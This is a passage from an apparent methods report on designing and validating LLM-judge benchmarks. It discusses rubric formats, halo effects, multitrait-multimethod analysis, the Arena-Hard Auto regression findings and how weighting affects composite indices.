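| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

Across five models and four benchmarks, the single rubric had the lowest or joint lowest error in 15 of 20 cases. Many of the differences in error were small, and on the essays GPT-4.1 did about equally well with three of the methods. The exceptions include the biology answers, where the list of items reduced the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, from 0.263 to 0.155 and also helped the two smallest OpenAI models. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt.

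The report's main figure is a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline models. The judges and the baseline models both used a single rubric, so the reduction mostly reflects better models and is of little help in choosing a format.

The answer keys may also favour the single rubric. For the essays, experts had read a general rubric and given one score from 1 to 6, and the single-rubric judge did the same task. Splitting the rubric changed the task, so the judge could agree less with the experts without judging the essays any worse. A model wrote the smaller criteria, and a program set their weights using artificial examples, so the poor results for decomposition are weak evidence against criteria written by experts. The five models are also old, and none was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering.

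RAND's advice to start with a single rubric is sensible because trying it takes the fewest resources. But *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading students' answers, cites earlier work that conflicts with this advice. That work suggests that giving an overall score is easier than scoring separate criteria for people, but harder for language models. Benchmark makers should test both formats on their own material.

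### Criteria for questions with no single right answer

Experts can write a checklist for a question without a right answer if the criteria cover the reasoning and leave the conclusion open. *MoReBench* (2025) has such criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. In an example from a summary published by Scale AI (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), chess students rely so heavily on an AI tutor that they are no longer learning to think for themselves, but cutting back its help might put them at a disadvantage in an important tournament. A criterion can require a response to weigh learning against the tournament without requiring it to favour either.

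Fifty-three experts, most of them with doctorates, wrote the criteria. Each criterion had to be objective, specific to the dilemma and about only one thing. Together, the criteria for a dilemma had to cover every important consideration without overlapping. The experts gave each criterion a weight and assigned it to one of five dimensions: identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, reasoning logically, helping the user and avoiding harm. A second expert reviewed each rubric and could add or change criteria, and the research team checked the result. The benchmark has 23,018 criteria, 20 to 49 for each dilemma.

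MoReBench tested whether its rubrics favoured one conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote low-, medium- and high-quality texts supporting an assigned conclusion, and another group wrote high-quality texts supporting the opposite one. The rubrics separated the three levels of quality, and the high-quality texts for opposite conclusions had similar average scores, 0.53 and 0.55. The published test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.03, so the true difference could be as large as 0.09. The rubrics could also favour the assigned conclusion in some dilemmas and the opposite one in others, and these biases could cancel out in the average.

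Even the high-quality texts scored only a little over half the maximum of 1. They were about 500 words long, and many good answers of that length would not cover every point in a rubric with more than 20 criteria. The scores may therefore reward coverage as well as judgement. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) raises a related doubt about the models' results. Their responses capture around 60% to 75% of the human rubrics, but they were answering a question rather than listing everything that matters, as the philosophers were. The paper therefore has models write rubrics too, to test whether the benchmark underrates what they can recognise.

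Two experts who checked whether responses met the criteria agreed well (0.75 after correcting for chance). That shows the criteria are clear, but not that they are the right ones. About 83% of the experts who wrote them came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and experts with different training might list other considerations. When the criteria leave the conclusion open, some of the disagreement about the conclusion becomes disagreement about which criteria to include.

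### Choosing a format and piloting the definitions

The makers of the memo benchmark could choose a format and test their definitions as follows.

1. Write down the decision that the scores will inform. To choose the best of five systems, comparisons are enough. To find out whether any system is good enough, the makers need a fixed standard, such as a reference memo that specialists already consider acceptable and that takes part in the comparisons. To tell developers what to improve, they need dimensions or a checklist.

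2. Move everything that someone can verify into a checklist. Whether a memo gets the fare revenue right should not depend on a grader's impression of its depth. An overall score or a comparison can then cover what remains, including anything the list leaves out.

3. Define each dimension with examples of difficult cases. For instance, the definitions should say whether a missing cost estimate lowers accuracy, depth or both. The scale should have no more levels than graders can tell apart, since *SoK* reports that finer labels lower agreement.

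4. Have at least three people grade about 30 memos independently. The makers should look for cases where one grader is higher on accuracy and lower on depth than another, but both give the same overall score. As with centrality and strength, the graders may be dividing one judgement in two different ways. The makers can redraw the boundary, merge the two dimensions or report only their combination.

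5. Try the revised definitions on new memos, because graders will remember what they decided about the old ones. If the same disagreements return, more detailed wording is unlikely to remove them. Statistical tests on a larger sample can then show whether the remaining dimensions measure different things.

6. Compare the two most promising formats on the same memos, and record how long each takes. In some pairs, the weaker memo should be the longer one, so that a grader can't succeed by rewarding length. A pilot of 30 memos is too small for this step. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in win rates as large as the one in JudgmentBench, the makers would need about 230 independent judgements in each format.

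## Testing whether the dimensions measure different things

A pilot on 30 memos can reveal badly drawn definitions, but showing whether two dimensions carry different information requires a larger sample. Suppose an LLM judge scores all 1,000 memos, and its scores for accuracy and depth correlate at 0.90. The accuracy scores then account for 81% of the variance in the depth scores (0.90²), so the depth score adds little, though the correlation does not show why the two are so closely related.

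### Why scores rise and fall together

Scores on different dimensions can be correlated because good work tends to be good in several ways. A system that reads the city's accounts carefully will get the fare revenue right, and will probably also notice how losing that revenue would affect the bus service. Overlapping definitions can also produce a correlation. If a missing cost estimate counts against both accuracy and depth, it will lower both scores whoever does the grading.

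The correlation could also come from a halo effect in the grader. Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, described raters who thought of a person as generally good or generally inferior and let that feeling influence their ratings of separate qualities. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, cite one of Thorndike's examples, in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63. Thorndike inferred a halo effect because the correlation was far higher than common sense would suggest. It is harder to infer one from a correlation between accuracy and depth, because those surely go together to some extent.

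Later psychologists tried, with limited success, to separate true halo, the real correlation between qualities, from illusory halo, the correlation that raters add. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, a 1993 review, found the two so hard to separate that it recommended a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. In the experiment reported in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated videotaped performances that varied widely in true halo. The correlations in their ratings changed only slightly, and only extreme differences between the tapes had a reliable effect. So even with human raters, the correlation between two sets of ratings can be a poor guide to how closely the qualities are related.

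Benchmark makers also can't measure a grader's halo once and subtract it from later scores. Murphy and Anhalt (1992) found in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* that halo was moderately stable when raters saw the same people doing the same things, but that the stability coefficient was only 0.20 when the behaviour changed.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. For the memo benchmark, the traits are the dimensions and the methods are a panel of experts and the LLM judge. Suppose both score the same 200 memos, with these invented results:

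| | Expert accuracy | Expert depth | Expert clarity | Judge accuracy | Judge depth | Judge clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert accuracy | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Expert depth | 0.50 | (0.75) | | | | |
| Expert clarity | 0.30 | 0.35 | (0.80) | | | |
| Judge accuracy | **0.55** | 0.48 | 0.33 | (0.95) | | |
| Judge depth | 0.52 | **0.50** | 0.36 | 0.90 | (0.95) | |
| Judge clarity | 0.30 | 0.32 | **0.60** | 0.45 | 0.48 | (0.95) |

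The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which here show how well a grader's scores match when the same grader scores the memos again. The bold figures compare the experts' scores with the judge's on the same dimension. They are all well above zero, so the two methods of measuring accuracy, depth or clarity agree to some extent, which is convergent evidence.

Discriminant evidence, which shows that the dimensions can be told apart, comes from comparing the bold figures with the others. The judge's accuracy scores should correlate more strongly with the experts' accuracy scores than with their depth scores. They do, but the correlations are 0.55 and 0.48, and with 200 memos a gap of 0.07 could easily be chance. The result for depth is worse. The judge's depth scores correlate at 0.50 with the experts' depth scores and at 0.52 with their accuracy scores, so they measure depth no better than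 they measure accuracy. Clarity clearly meets the requirement, since its correlation of 0.60 is far above every correlation between one grader's clarity scores and the other's accuracy or depth scores. Campbell and Fiske admit that this requirement may look too obvious to state, but they found that published tests often failed it.

A harder requirement is that two graders' scores for the same dimension should correlate more strongly than either grader's scores for different dimensions. The judge fails this badly on accuracy, where its scores correlate at 0.55 with the experts' scores, while its own scores for different dimensions correlate at 0.90. The experts' scores for different dimensions correlate at only 0.50, but some of that difference is due to noise, which lowers correlations and affects the experts more. Correcting for noise, by dividing each correlation by the square root of the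 product of the two reliabilities, raises the experts' figure to 0.65 and the judge's to 0.95, so most of the difference remains.

Campbell and Fiske also check whether the pattern of relationships is the same in every part of the table. Here accuracy and depth are always the most closely related pair, followed by depth and clarity, then accuracy and clarity. The link between accuracy and depth is therefore real, though the judge seems to exaggerate it. The simplest interpretation is that the judge forms one impression of a memo's content and a partly separate one of its clarity. The makers could reasonably report the judge's clarity scores separately, but they have little reason to present its accuracy and depth scores as two findings.

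The same comparisons once undermined a published test of social intelligence. Three of its parts, covering memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the parts of a mental alertness test that used similar tasks. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the results completely failed to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension.

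The matrix works best when the methods are as different as possible. If a second LLM judge replaced the experts, the two judges might agree because they share a bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a possible case of this. Models filled in questionnaires about their own behaviour, and people and LLM judges rated samples of that behaviour. For responsiveness, a broad helpfulness trait, the questionnaires correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. With 25 models, the evidence that this gap is real is weak (p = 0.04, with no correction for testing several traits). Without the human ratings, though, a researcher would have reported good convergent evidence.

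### Factor loadings and the heterotrait-monotrait ratio

A benchmark with ten dimensions produces too many correlations to compare by eye. Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for them. If there is only one factor, a score's loading is its correlation with that factor, and the correlation between any two scores should equal the product of their loadings. The judge's scores for the memos fit loadings of 0.92 for accuracy, 0.98 for depth and 0.49 for clarity, so the correlation between accuracy and depth should be 0.92 × 0.98, or 0.90. The factor accounts for 96% of the variance in depth but only 24% in clarity.

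With only three dimensions, the correlations can't test whether one factor is enough, because a one-factor model can usually fit all three exactly. With four or more dimensions, the data can contradict the model. If the analysis finds several factors, each dimension should load mainly on its own factor. Large loadings on several factors, called high cross-loadings, suggest that the scores do not separate the intended qualities. In factor collapse, one factor accounts for most of the variation in dimensions that were supposed to be distinct.

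The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) summarises the comparison for one pair of dimensions:

HTMT = r₁₂ / √(r₁₁ × r₂₂)

Here r₁₂ is the average absolute correlation between a measurement of one dimension and a measurement of the other, and r₁₁ and r₂₂ are the average absolute correlations between different measurements of the same dimension. If the ratio is near 1, measurements of different dimensions correlate about as strongly as measurements of the same dimension. A ratio above the usual threshold of 0.85 counts as evidence that the dimensions are not distinct.

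Treating the experts and the judge as two measurements of each dimension gives four correlations between accuracy and depth (0.50, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.90), which average 0.60. The experts' scores correlate with the judge's at 0.55 on accuracy and 0.50 on depth, so the ratio is 0.60 / √(0.55 × 0.50), or about 1.14. Without the judge's 0.90, the ratio is 0.95, still above the threshold. For accuracy and clarity, it is 0.60, well below the threshold.

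### Five dimensions on Arena-Hard Auto

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested Arena-Hard Auto, a widely used benchmark, in this way. The benchmark consists of 500 difficult queries from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. An LLM judge compares each model's response with that of a fixed baseline model.

Feuer and colleagues used four judges: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, QwQ-32B from Alibaba, and DeepSeek-R1-32B from DeepSeek. In a single reply, each judge compared two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Each comparison had five possible results, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which the researchers converted to scores from 1 to 5.

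They then tried to predict the overall verdict from the five dimension scores with a regression:

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

The weights b₀ to b₅ are those that best fit the verdicts. R² is the share of the variance in verdicts that the fitted equation accounts for. A second version added the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores, in case the judge combined the dimensions in a more complicated way. The table gives the variance that this second version left unexplained.

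| Judge | R², simple version | R², with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

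The dimension scores were also very similar. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlations between most pairs of dimensions exceeded 0.93, and the factor analysis showed high cross-loadings. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could not meaningfully tell the dimensions apart. Conciseness looked more distinct than the rest, but the judges largely ignored it in their overall verdicts.

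Arena-Hard Auto converts the raw verdicts into ratings similar to chess Elo ratings and ranks models by them. It does this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the wins and losses, counting strong preferences three times as much as weak ones. When Feuer and colleagues repeated the regression on these ratings, R² rose to 0.998. They argue that the conversion hides how inconsistent the verdicts are and makes the ranking look more trustworthy than it is.

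### Other explanations for the Arena-Hard results

The models that Feuer and colleagues used for the correlations differed enormously in ability. They included both GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. GPT-4's responses are presumably more correct, more complete and better written, so even a perfect judge would rank GPT-4 above OPT-125M on most dimensions.

Averaging makes this effect much stronger. Suppose that half the variance in the memo benchmark's accuracy and depth scores comes from differences between systems that affect both dimensions equally. The other half comes from the individual memos, and in that half the two scores correlate at only 0.30. The correlation across individual memos is then 0.65, but it rises to 0.99 if the makers first average each system's scores over 100 questions, because averaging removes most of the variation that distinguishes the dimensions. If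 the correlations above 0.93 compare models' average scores, they are weak evidence that the judges confuse the dimensions within a single response.

Some of the overlap also came from the instructions. According to the prompt, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, and correctness includes following any instructions about style and formatting. A judge that followed these definitions exactly would produce correlated scores even without a halo effect.

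Feuer and colleagues had judges score correctness, conciseness and style separately to check whether the results came from scoring everything in one reply. The raw scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so a halo effect within a single reply is less likely to have produced the rankings. The stable ranking does not show that the judges confused the dimensions, because it would also occur if better models were better at most things.

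Some verdicts may also be unexplained because the regression used one set of weights for all tasks, while the prompt asked judges to decide how much each dimension mattered for the task at hand. Suppose a judge decides half the questions purely on correctness and the other half purely on style, and the two scores are uncorrelated and equally variable. The dimension scores then determine every verdict, but the regression explains only 50% of the variance. If the two scores instead correlated at 0.93 on individual responses, it would explain about 97%. Changes in weights between tasks could therefore have a large effect, but only if the dimensions are less alike on individual responses than the reported correlations suggest.

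A coarse scale also loses information. Suppose a judge combines the dimensions with fixed weights, and the totals follow a bell curve centred on a tie. If the judge reports only which response is better, a linear regression explains about 64% of the variance in its verdicts. A five-step scale loses less information, unless the judge uses only a few of the steps.

An overall verdict can also reflect something outside the listed criteria. In Feuer and colleagues' study this would be a fault, because the prompt told judges to use only the five criteria. But the memo benchmark's makers might want the overall score to reflect problems the dimensions miss, such as a lack of legal power.

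Missing data may have affected the worst results. When the software couldn't extract a verdict from a reply, Feuer and colleagues recorded a tie. This happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's dimension scores in the runs without reasoning, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. An artificial tie on a dimension can make a judge look inconsistent if its overall verdict was readable. Changing weights and a coarse scale could explain much of GPT-4o-mini's 26%. These causes seem less likely to explain nearly all of DeepSeek's 90%, so that judge probably did give verdicts that were only weakly related to its own dimension scores.

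Averaging over many questions can produce the near-perfect fit after the Elo conversion, without any special property of Elo ratings. Suppose the dimension scores explain 70% of the variance in individual verdicts, with 30 points from stable differences between models and 40 from differences between questions. The remaining 30 points are noise, independent from one question to the next. Averaging over 500 questions keeps the 30 points from stable differences and divides the rest by 500, leaving 30.08 points explained and 0.06 unexplained. R² is then 30.08 / 30.14, or 0.998.

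The number of models also affects the fit. If the Elo regression used the same set as the correlations, it had only 12 models. With 12 models, five random predictors would explain about 45% of the variance on average. The version with squares and products has 20 terms, so it would fit 12 models perfectly whatever the data were. Feuer and colleagues are still right that the fit of the final ratings provides almost no information about individual verdicts. Averaging removes noise from the ratings, but all of that noise remains when someone uses the judge to choose between two particular responses.

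### Evidence from newer judges

GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other three judges are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the verdict regression on Arena-Hard Auto with 2026 models. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) builds on the method but quotes the original figures.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) ran a related regression on a newer judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored responses for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The judge also recorded whether each response refused or complied with the request. That verdict explained 39.7% of the variance in the sycophancy scores, and no formula based on the verdict alone could have explained more than 41.5%. The figure is low because a refuse-or-comply verdict carries too little information to predict the score, so it doesn't show that the judge was inconsistent.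 The judge also used the scale's intermediate points, 2 and 4, in only 0.81% of its votes, so its scores were much coarser than the scale allowed.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether judges separate dimensions. Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt for each dimension. Experts and crowd workers had already rated the same summaries.

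Haldar and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical scores and 0 for chance agreement, to measure how closely each source's scores for different dimensions agreed. The average was 0.45 for the crowd workers, with no pair of dimensions below 0.36, compared with 0.05 for the experts, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen. Positive and negative values can cancel in an average, but ignoring the signs still gives lower averages than the crowd workers': 0.27 for the experts, 0.34 for Gemma and 0.21 for Qwen.

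However, the judges did not group the dimensions as the experts did. In the experts' scores, agreement was 0.52 between coherence and relevance and 0.43 between consistency and fluency. Gemma's scores agreed most on coherence and fluency (0.53), while its scores for consistency and fluency disagreed more than chance would predict (−0.42). Gemma's four scores would often give a different picture of a summary's strengths and weaknesses than the experts' scores.

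Even the finding that the judges separate the dimensions is less certain than it seems, because alpha also falls when one set of scores is higher than the other. Suppose a judge gives four summaries 5, 5, 4 and 4 for consistency and 3, 3, 2 and 2 for fluency. The scores rise and fall together perfectly, but alpha is −0.4. Haldar and colleagues found a similar mismatch on fluency, where both judges' alphas with the experts were negative although their rankings of the summaries agreed modestly with the experts'. The judges had mostly given lower scores than the experts. Ordinary correlations between the dimensions would show whether the judges separate them or just score some more harshly.

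A more recent system had mixed results on Campbell and Fiske's requirements. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) measured six personality traits in language models that simulate users, with methods that included open-ended answers scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Two methods' scores for the same trait agreed better than chance in 99% of 360 tests. They agreed better than different methods' scores for different traits in 79%, and better than one method's scores for different traits in 71%. All three conditions held in 68%. On two further datasets, creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the hardest traits to distinguish, which is unsurprising because their ordinary meanings overlap.

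Many recent papers report only half of this evidence. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several LLM judges scored 72 research ideas on six dimensions. The scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59 on average, slightly above the 0.57 between the experts themselves. This is good convergent evidence, but a judge that gave each idea the same score on all six dimensions could also do well if the experts' scores were similar across dimensions. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) reports weak correlations between six dimensions and concludes that they carry distinct signals, but it doesn't check the scores against an outside measure, and random scores would also be weakly correlated.

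### Separating the explanations

A benchmark's makers can distinguish real ability, overlapping definitions and halo with three checks, which give different results depending on the cause.

| Cause of the correlation | Remove system averages | Score each dimension in a separate call | Change one quality in a memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better systems do better on everything | Correlation falls | Little change | Only that dimension's score moves |
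| Definitions overlap | Little change | Little change | Both scores move, for experts as well |
| Halo | Little change | Correlation often falls | Both scores move for the judge, but less for experts |

The easiest check uses scores the makers already have. For each dimension, they subtract the system's average and the question's average from every memo's score, add back the overall average, and then correlate the results across dimensions. This removes the effects of strong systems and easy questions. If the judge's correlation between accuracy and depth falls from 0.90 to 0.30, most of the original correlation came from differences between systems and between questions. If it stays at 0.85, halo and overlapping definitions become more likely explanations, but a system may also write some memos more carefully than others. Repeating the calculation with the experts' scores helps to show how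 much of the remaining correlation comes from the memos themselves.

For the next check, the judge scores each dimension in a new conversation, without seeing its other scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that this roughly halved a measure of halo in essay grading. But separate calls add separate random errors, which lower the correlation between dimensions even if halo is unchanged. Suppose the correlation between accuracy and depth falls from 0.90 to 0.72, and repeated calls for the same dimension correlate at 0.80. Corrected for noise, the new correlation is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.90. The corrected figure before was 0.95, so most of the apparent improvement was noise. Separate calls also can't remove halo completely, since the judge may form the same general impression of the memo each time.

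The most informative check is to build a set of memos in which the qualities are unrelated. The benchmark's makers could take 50 accurate, deep memos and write three altered versions of each, one with false figures, one without its most important considerations, and one with both faults. With the originals included, every combination is equally common, so accuracy and depth are uncorrelated. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses similar edits, each meant to harm a grant proposal on only one of six aspects of quality.

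Suppose the false figures lower the judge's accuracy score by 2 points and its depth score by 1.6. The drop in depth may be halo, or it may be deserved, because a false revenue figure can also spoil the reasoning that depends on it. To find out which, the makers should have experts score the same versions without knowing what changed. If the experts lower depth by only 0.3 points, most of the judge's 1.6 is probably halo or a misreading of the definition. If they lower it by 1.5, the definitions overlap, and the makers need to rewrite them or accept that the two scores partly measure the same thing.

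Two correlated dimensions can still be worth keeping if a decision depends on the cases where they disagree. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts at consulting tasks on five criteria. Every pair of criteria correlated at 0.45 or more, but each criterion still added information about whether an attempt was acceptable. Similarly, most memos with deep analysis may also be accurate, but a city would want to know about one that reasons well from an invented revenue figure.

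## Combining several dimensions into one score

Suppose a city must choose between two systems and has trustworthy scores for their accuracy and depth. System A averages 9 for accuracy and 3 for depth, while system B averages 6 for both. More grading would make these scores more precise but would not show which system is better, because that depends on how much depth the city would give up for accuracy. Anyone who publishes a single ranking makes that judgement for the city, even if they only average the scores.

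### Rules for combining scores

| Rule | A (9 and 3) | B (6 and 6) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 6.0 | 6.0 | Tie |
| Average, 60% accuracy and 40% depth | 6.6 | 6.0 | A |
| Average, 40% accuracy and 60% depth | 5.4 | 6.0 | B |
| Product | 27 | 36 | B |
| At least 4 on both dimensions | Fails | Passes | B |
| Profile with no total | 9 and 3 | 6 and 6 | No ranking |

A weighted average assumes a fixed trade-off between dimensions. If accuracy has a weight of 60% and depth 40%, two points of accuracy always count as much as three points of depth, so a memo that scores 10 for accuracy and 0 for depth ties with one that scores 6 for both. This rule is unsuitable for a city that wouldn't consider those two memos equally good.

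Multiplying the scores penalizes a low score on one dimension more than adding them does. An extra point of depth would add 9 to A's product, while an extra point of accuracy would add only 3. Multiplying makes sense if each quality is worth little without the other. It makes most sense when the product has a meaning of its own. In LMCA, for example, centrality times strength is the share of a position that a critique refutes. Accuracy times depth has no such meaning, and the ranking can depend on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 10, a system with scores of 8 and 3 has a product of 24, just behind the 25 of a system with two 5s. If the same levels were numbered from 2 to 12, the products would be 50 and 49, and the order would reverse.

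The makers also have to decide whether to multiply the two scores before or after averaging across memos. Suppose A scores 9 and 3 on every memo, while B scores 10 and 2 on half its memos and 2 and 10 on the other half. B averages 6 on both dimensions, so averaging first puts B ahead, 36 to 27. But each of B's memos has a product of 20, so multiplying first puts A ahead, 27 to 20. Multiplying first suits officials who use one memo at a time, since one memo's depth doesn't improve another.

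A minimum threshold suits a requirement that nothing else can make up for, such as the city's legal power to act. But with a threshold of 4, a system that averages 3.9 fails and one that averages 4.1 passes, even if the gap is well within grading error. The city also needs another rule to choose among the systems that pass.

A profile, which reports each dimension separately, lets readers decide how to weigh the dimensions and shows differences that a total hides. In *MoReBench*, the benchmark of moral dilemmas, models met over 80% of the criteria on avoiding harm but fewer than half of those on reasoning logically. Experts gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3, and the total adds up the weights of the criteria a response meets. About 39% of the criteria concern identifying relevant considerations and 24% concern logic, so logic's influence on the total depends partly on how many criteria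 the experts happened to write about it.

### Stated weights and actual influence

Two dimensions with equal weights can have unequal influence on a ranking, because influence also depends on how much systems' scores vary. If every system scored exactly 7 for clarity, clarity would have no effect on the order whatever its weight. Suppose systems' average scores have a standard deviation of 2 for accuracy and 0.5 for depth, and the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. With weights of 0.5 each, accuracy contributes 0.5² × 2² = 1 to the variance of the total score, and depth contributes 0.5² × 0.5² = 0.0625. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 94% of the variance.

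When the dimensions are correlated, the calculation needs their covariances as well. For a total T made from scores x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on:

var(T) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

share of dimension i = wᵢ cov(xᵢ, T) / var(T)

The covariance of a score with itself is its variance, and the shares add up to 100%. The covariances matter a lot, at least when the components are whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks. If accuracy and depth correlated at 0.73 in the example, accuracy's share would fall to 83% and depth's would rise to 17%. Some of depth's share would come from its overlap with accuracy. Strong correlations also make the choice of weights less important, because a system that leads on one dimension usually leads on the others.

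A gap between stated and actual influence is not always a fault. If the systems are about equally deep, depth should have little effect on their ranking. But if the scores are close together because graders avoid the ends of the scale, real differences in depth will count for too little. The makers could divide each dimension's scores by their standard deviation to even out the influence, but this would magnify noise if most of depth's small spread were noise. It would also make the total depend on which systems took part, so adding one very shallow system could change the order of two others.

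### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues launched in August 2026, is a weighted average of three benchmarks. LMCA, which compares models' ratings of arguments with experts' ratings, counts for 60%. ACCoRD, the test for contradictions, and DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, count for 20% each. Each benchmark's score runs from 0, the level of random guessing, to 100.

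DTBench's questions are about situations where someone can predict an agent's choice or the agent deals with copies of itself. In the best-known case, Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because that choice is evidence that the box is full. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is inside. A grader can check an answer about what each theory recommends, but philosophers still disagree about which theory is correct.

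The index leaves out the dataset's other 130 questions, which are about which recommendation a model itself favours. Including them would have required the index's makers to decide which theory deserves points. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) measures how far its models agree with each theory, which is informative even though higher agreement isn't a better result.

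The index has a ceiling below 100 because LMCA's noise ceiling is about 85. Cooper and colleagues put the ceilings of the other two at about 100, which gives:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5, the highest-scoring model at the launch, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. If Opus 5 is near the top of DTBench, as the leading models are, almost all of the remaining gap of about 17 points comes from LMCA and ACCoRD.

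Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. Random guessing gets 40%, according to Epoch AI, so if the index converts accuracy linearly, Fable 5 scores (98 − 40) / 60, or about 97 out of 100. DTBench then adds 19.3 points to Fable 5's index score. A model that answered every question correctly would get 20, only 0.7 points more, and Fable 5 could make up the difference by scoring 1.1 points higher than that model on LMCA.

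Despite its nominal 20% weight, DTBench therefore does very little to separate leading models. If their scores were uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 5 on LMCA, 5 on ACCoRD and 1 on DTBench, LMCA would account for 90% of the variance in the index, ACCoRD for 10% and DTBench for 0.4%. DTBench still matters a great deal in comparisons with older models. An older model that answered 70% of DTBench questions correctly would get 10 points from it, 9.3 fewer than Fable 5. The index thus measures a somewhat different mixture of abilities when comparing leading models than when comparing models released over several years.

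Cooper and colleagues plan to retire benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, which will change what a given score means. If they dropped DTBench and kept the weights of the other two benchmarks in the same proportion, those weights would become 75% and 25%, and the ceiling would fall to about 89. Assuming Opus 5 matches Fable 5 on DTBench, its index score would drop from 73.6 to about 68 without any change in the model. Anyone tracking progress across the two versions of the index would need to recalculate the old scores.

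A combined score also needs a rule for missing answers. Fable 5 refused some questions, and Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5's answers in those cases, so Fable 5's score reflects both models. Counting refusals as failures would have been equally defensible if the aim was to measure what a user of Fable 5 alone would get.

### Scoring a model's ratings in LMCA

LMCA also has to combine dimensions, because a model can match an expert on clarity and miss badly on strength. In the 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues used a weighted loss, where 0 is a perfect match. It is also the measure behind the gaps between raters and the panel's average. If Δ stands for the absolute difference between the model's score and the human's, the loss for one critique is:

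0.5 Δoverall + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δclarity + 0.1 Δcorrectness + 0.05 Δdead weight + 0.05 Δsingle issue

For the critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, Cooper gave 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality, while Claude Opus 4 gave 0.9, 1 and 0.9. They agreed on everything else, including a 1 for centrality, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. Of that, 0.63 comes from the overall score and the product. Raters start from the product when they choose the overall score, so a single misjudgement about how much damage a critique does usually adds to both terms.

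If the human's clarity score is below 0.5, the formula changes to:

0.5 Δoverall + 0.5 Δclarity

This is because someone who cannot tell what a critique means cannot reliably judge its strength or correctness. A model should recognise that the critique is unclear, but matching the human's guesses on the other dimensions would show little. The rule sensibly uses the human's clarity score rather than the model's, since a model could otherwise avoid being tested on strength by calling critiques unclear.

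The cut-off creates a jump in the loss. If a model's clarity score is 0.4 too high and its other scores are perfect, the loss is 0.04 when the human gave 0.51 for clarity and 0.20 when the human gave 0.49, although no rater could defend a distinction that fine. Changing the weights gradually between, say, 0.4 and 0.6 would avoid the jump but make the formula longer.

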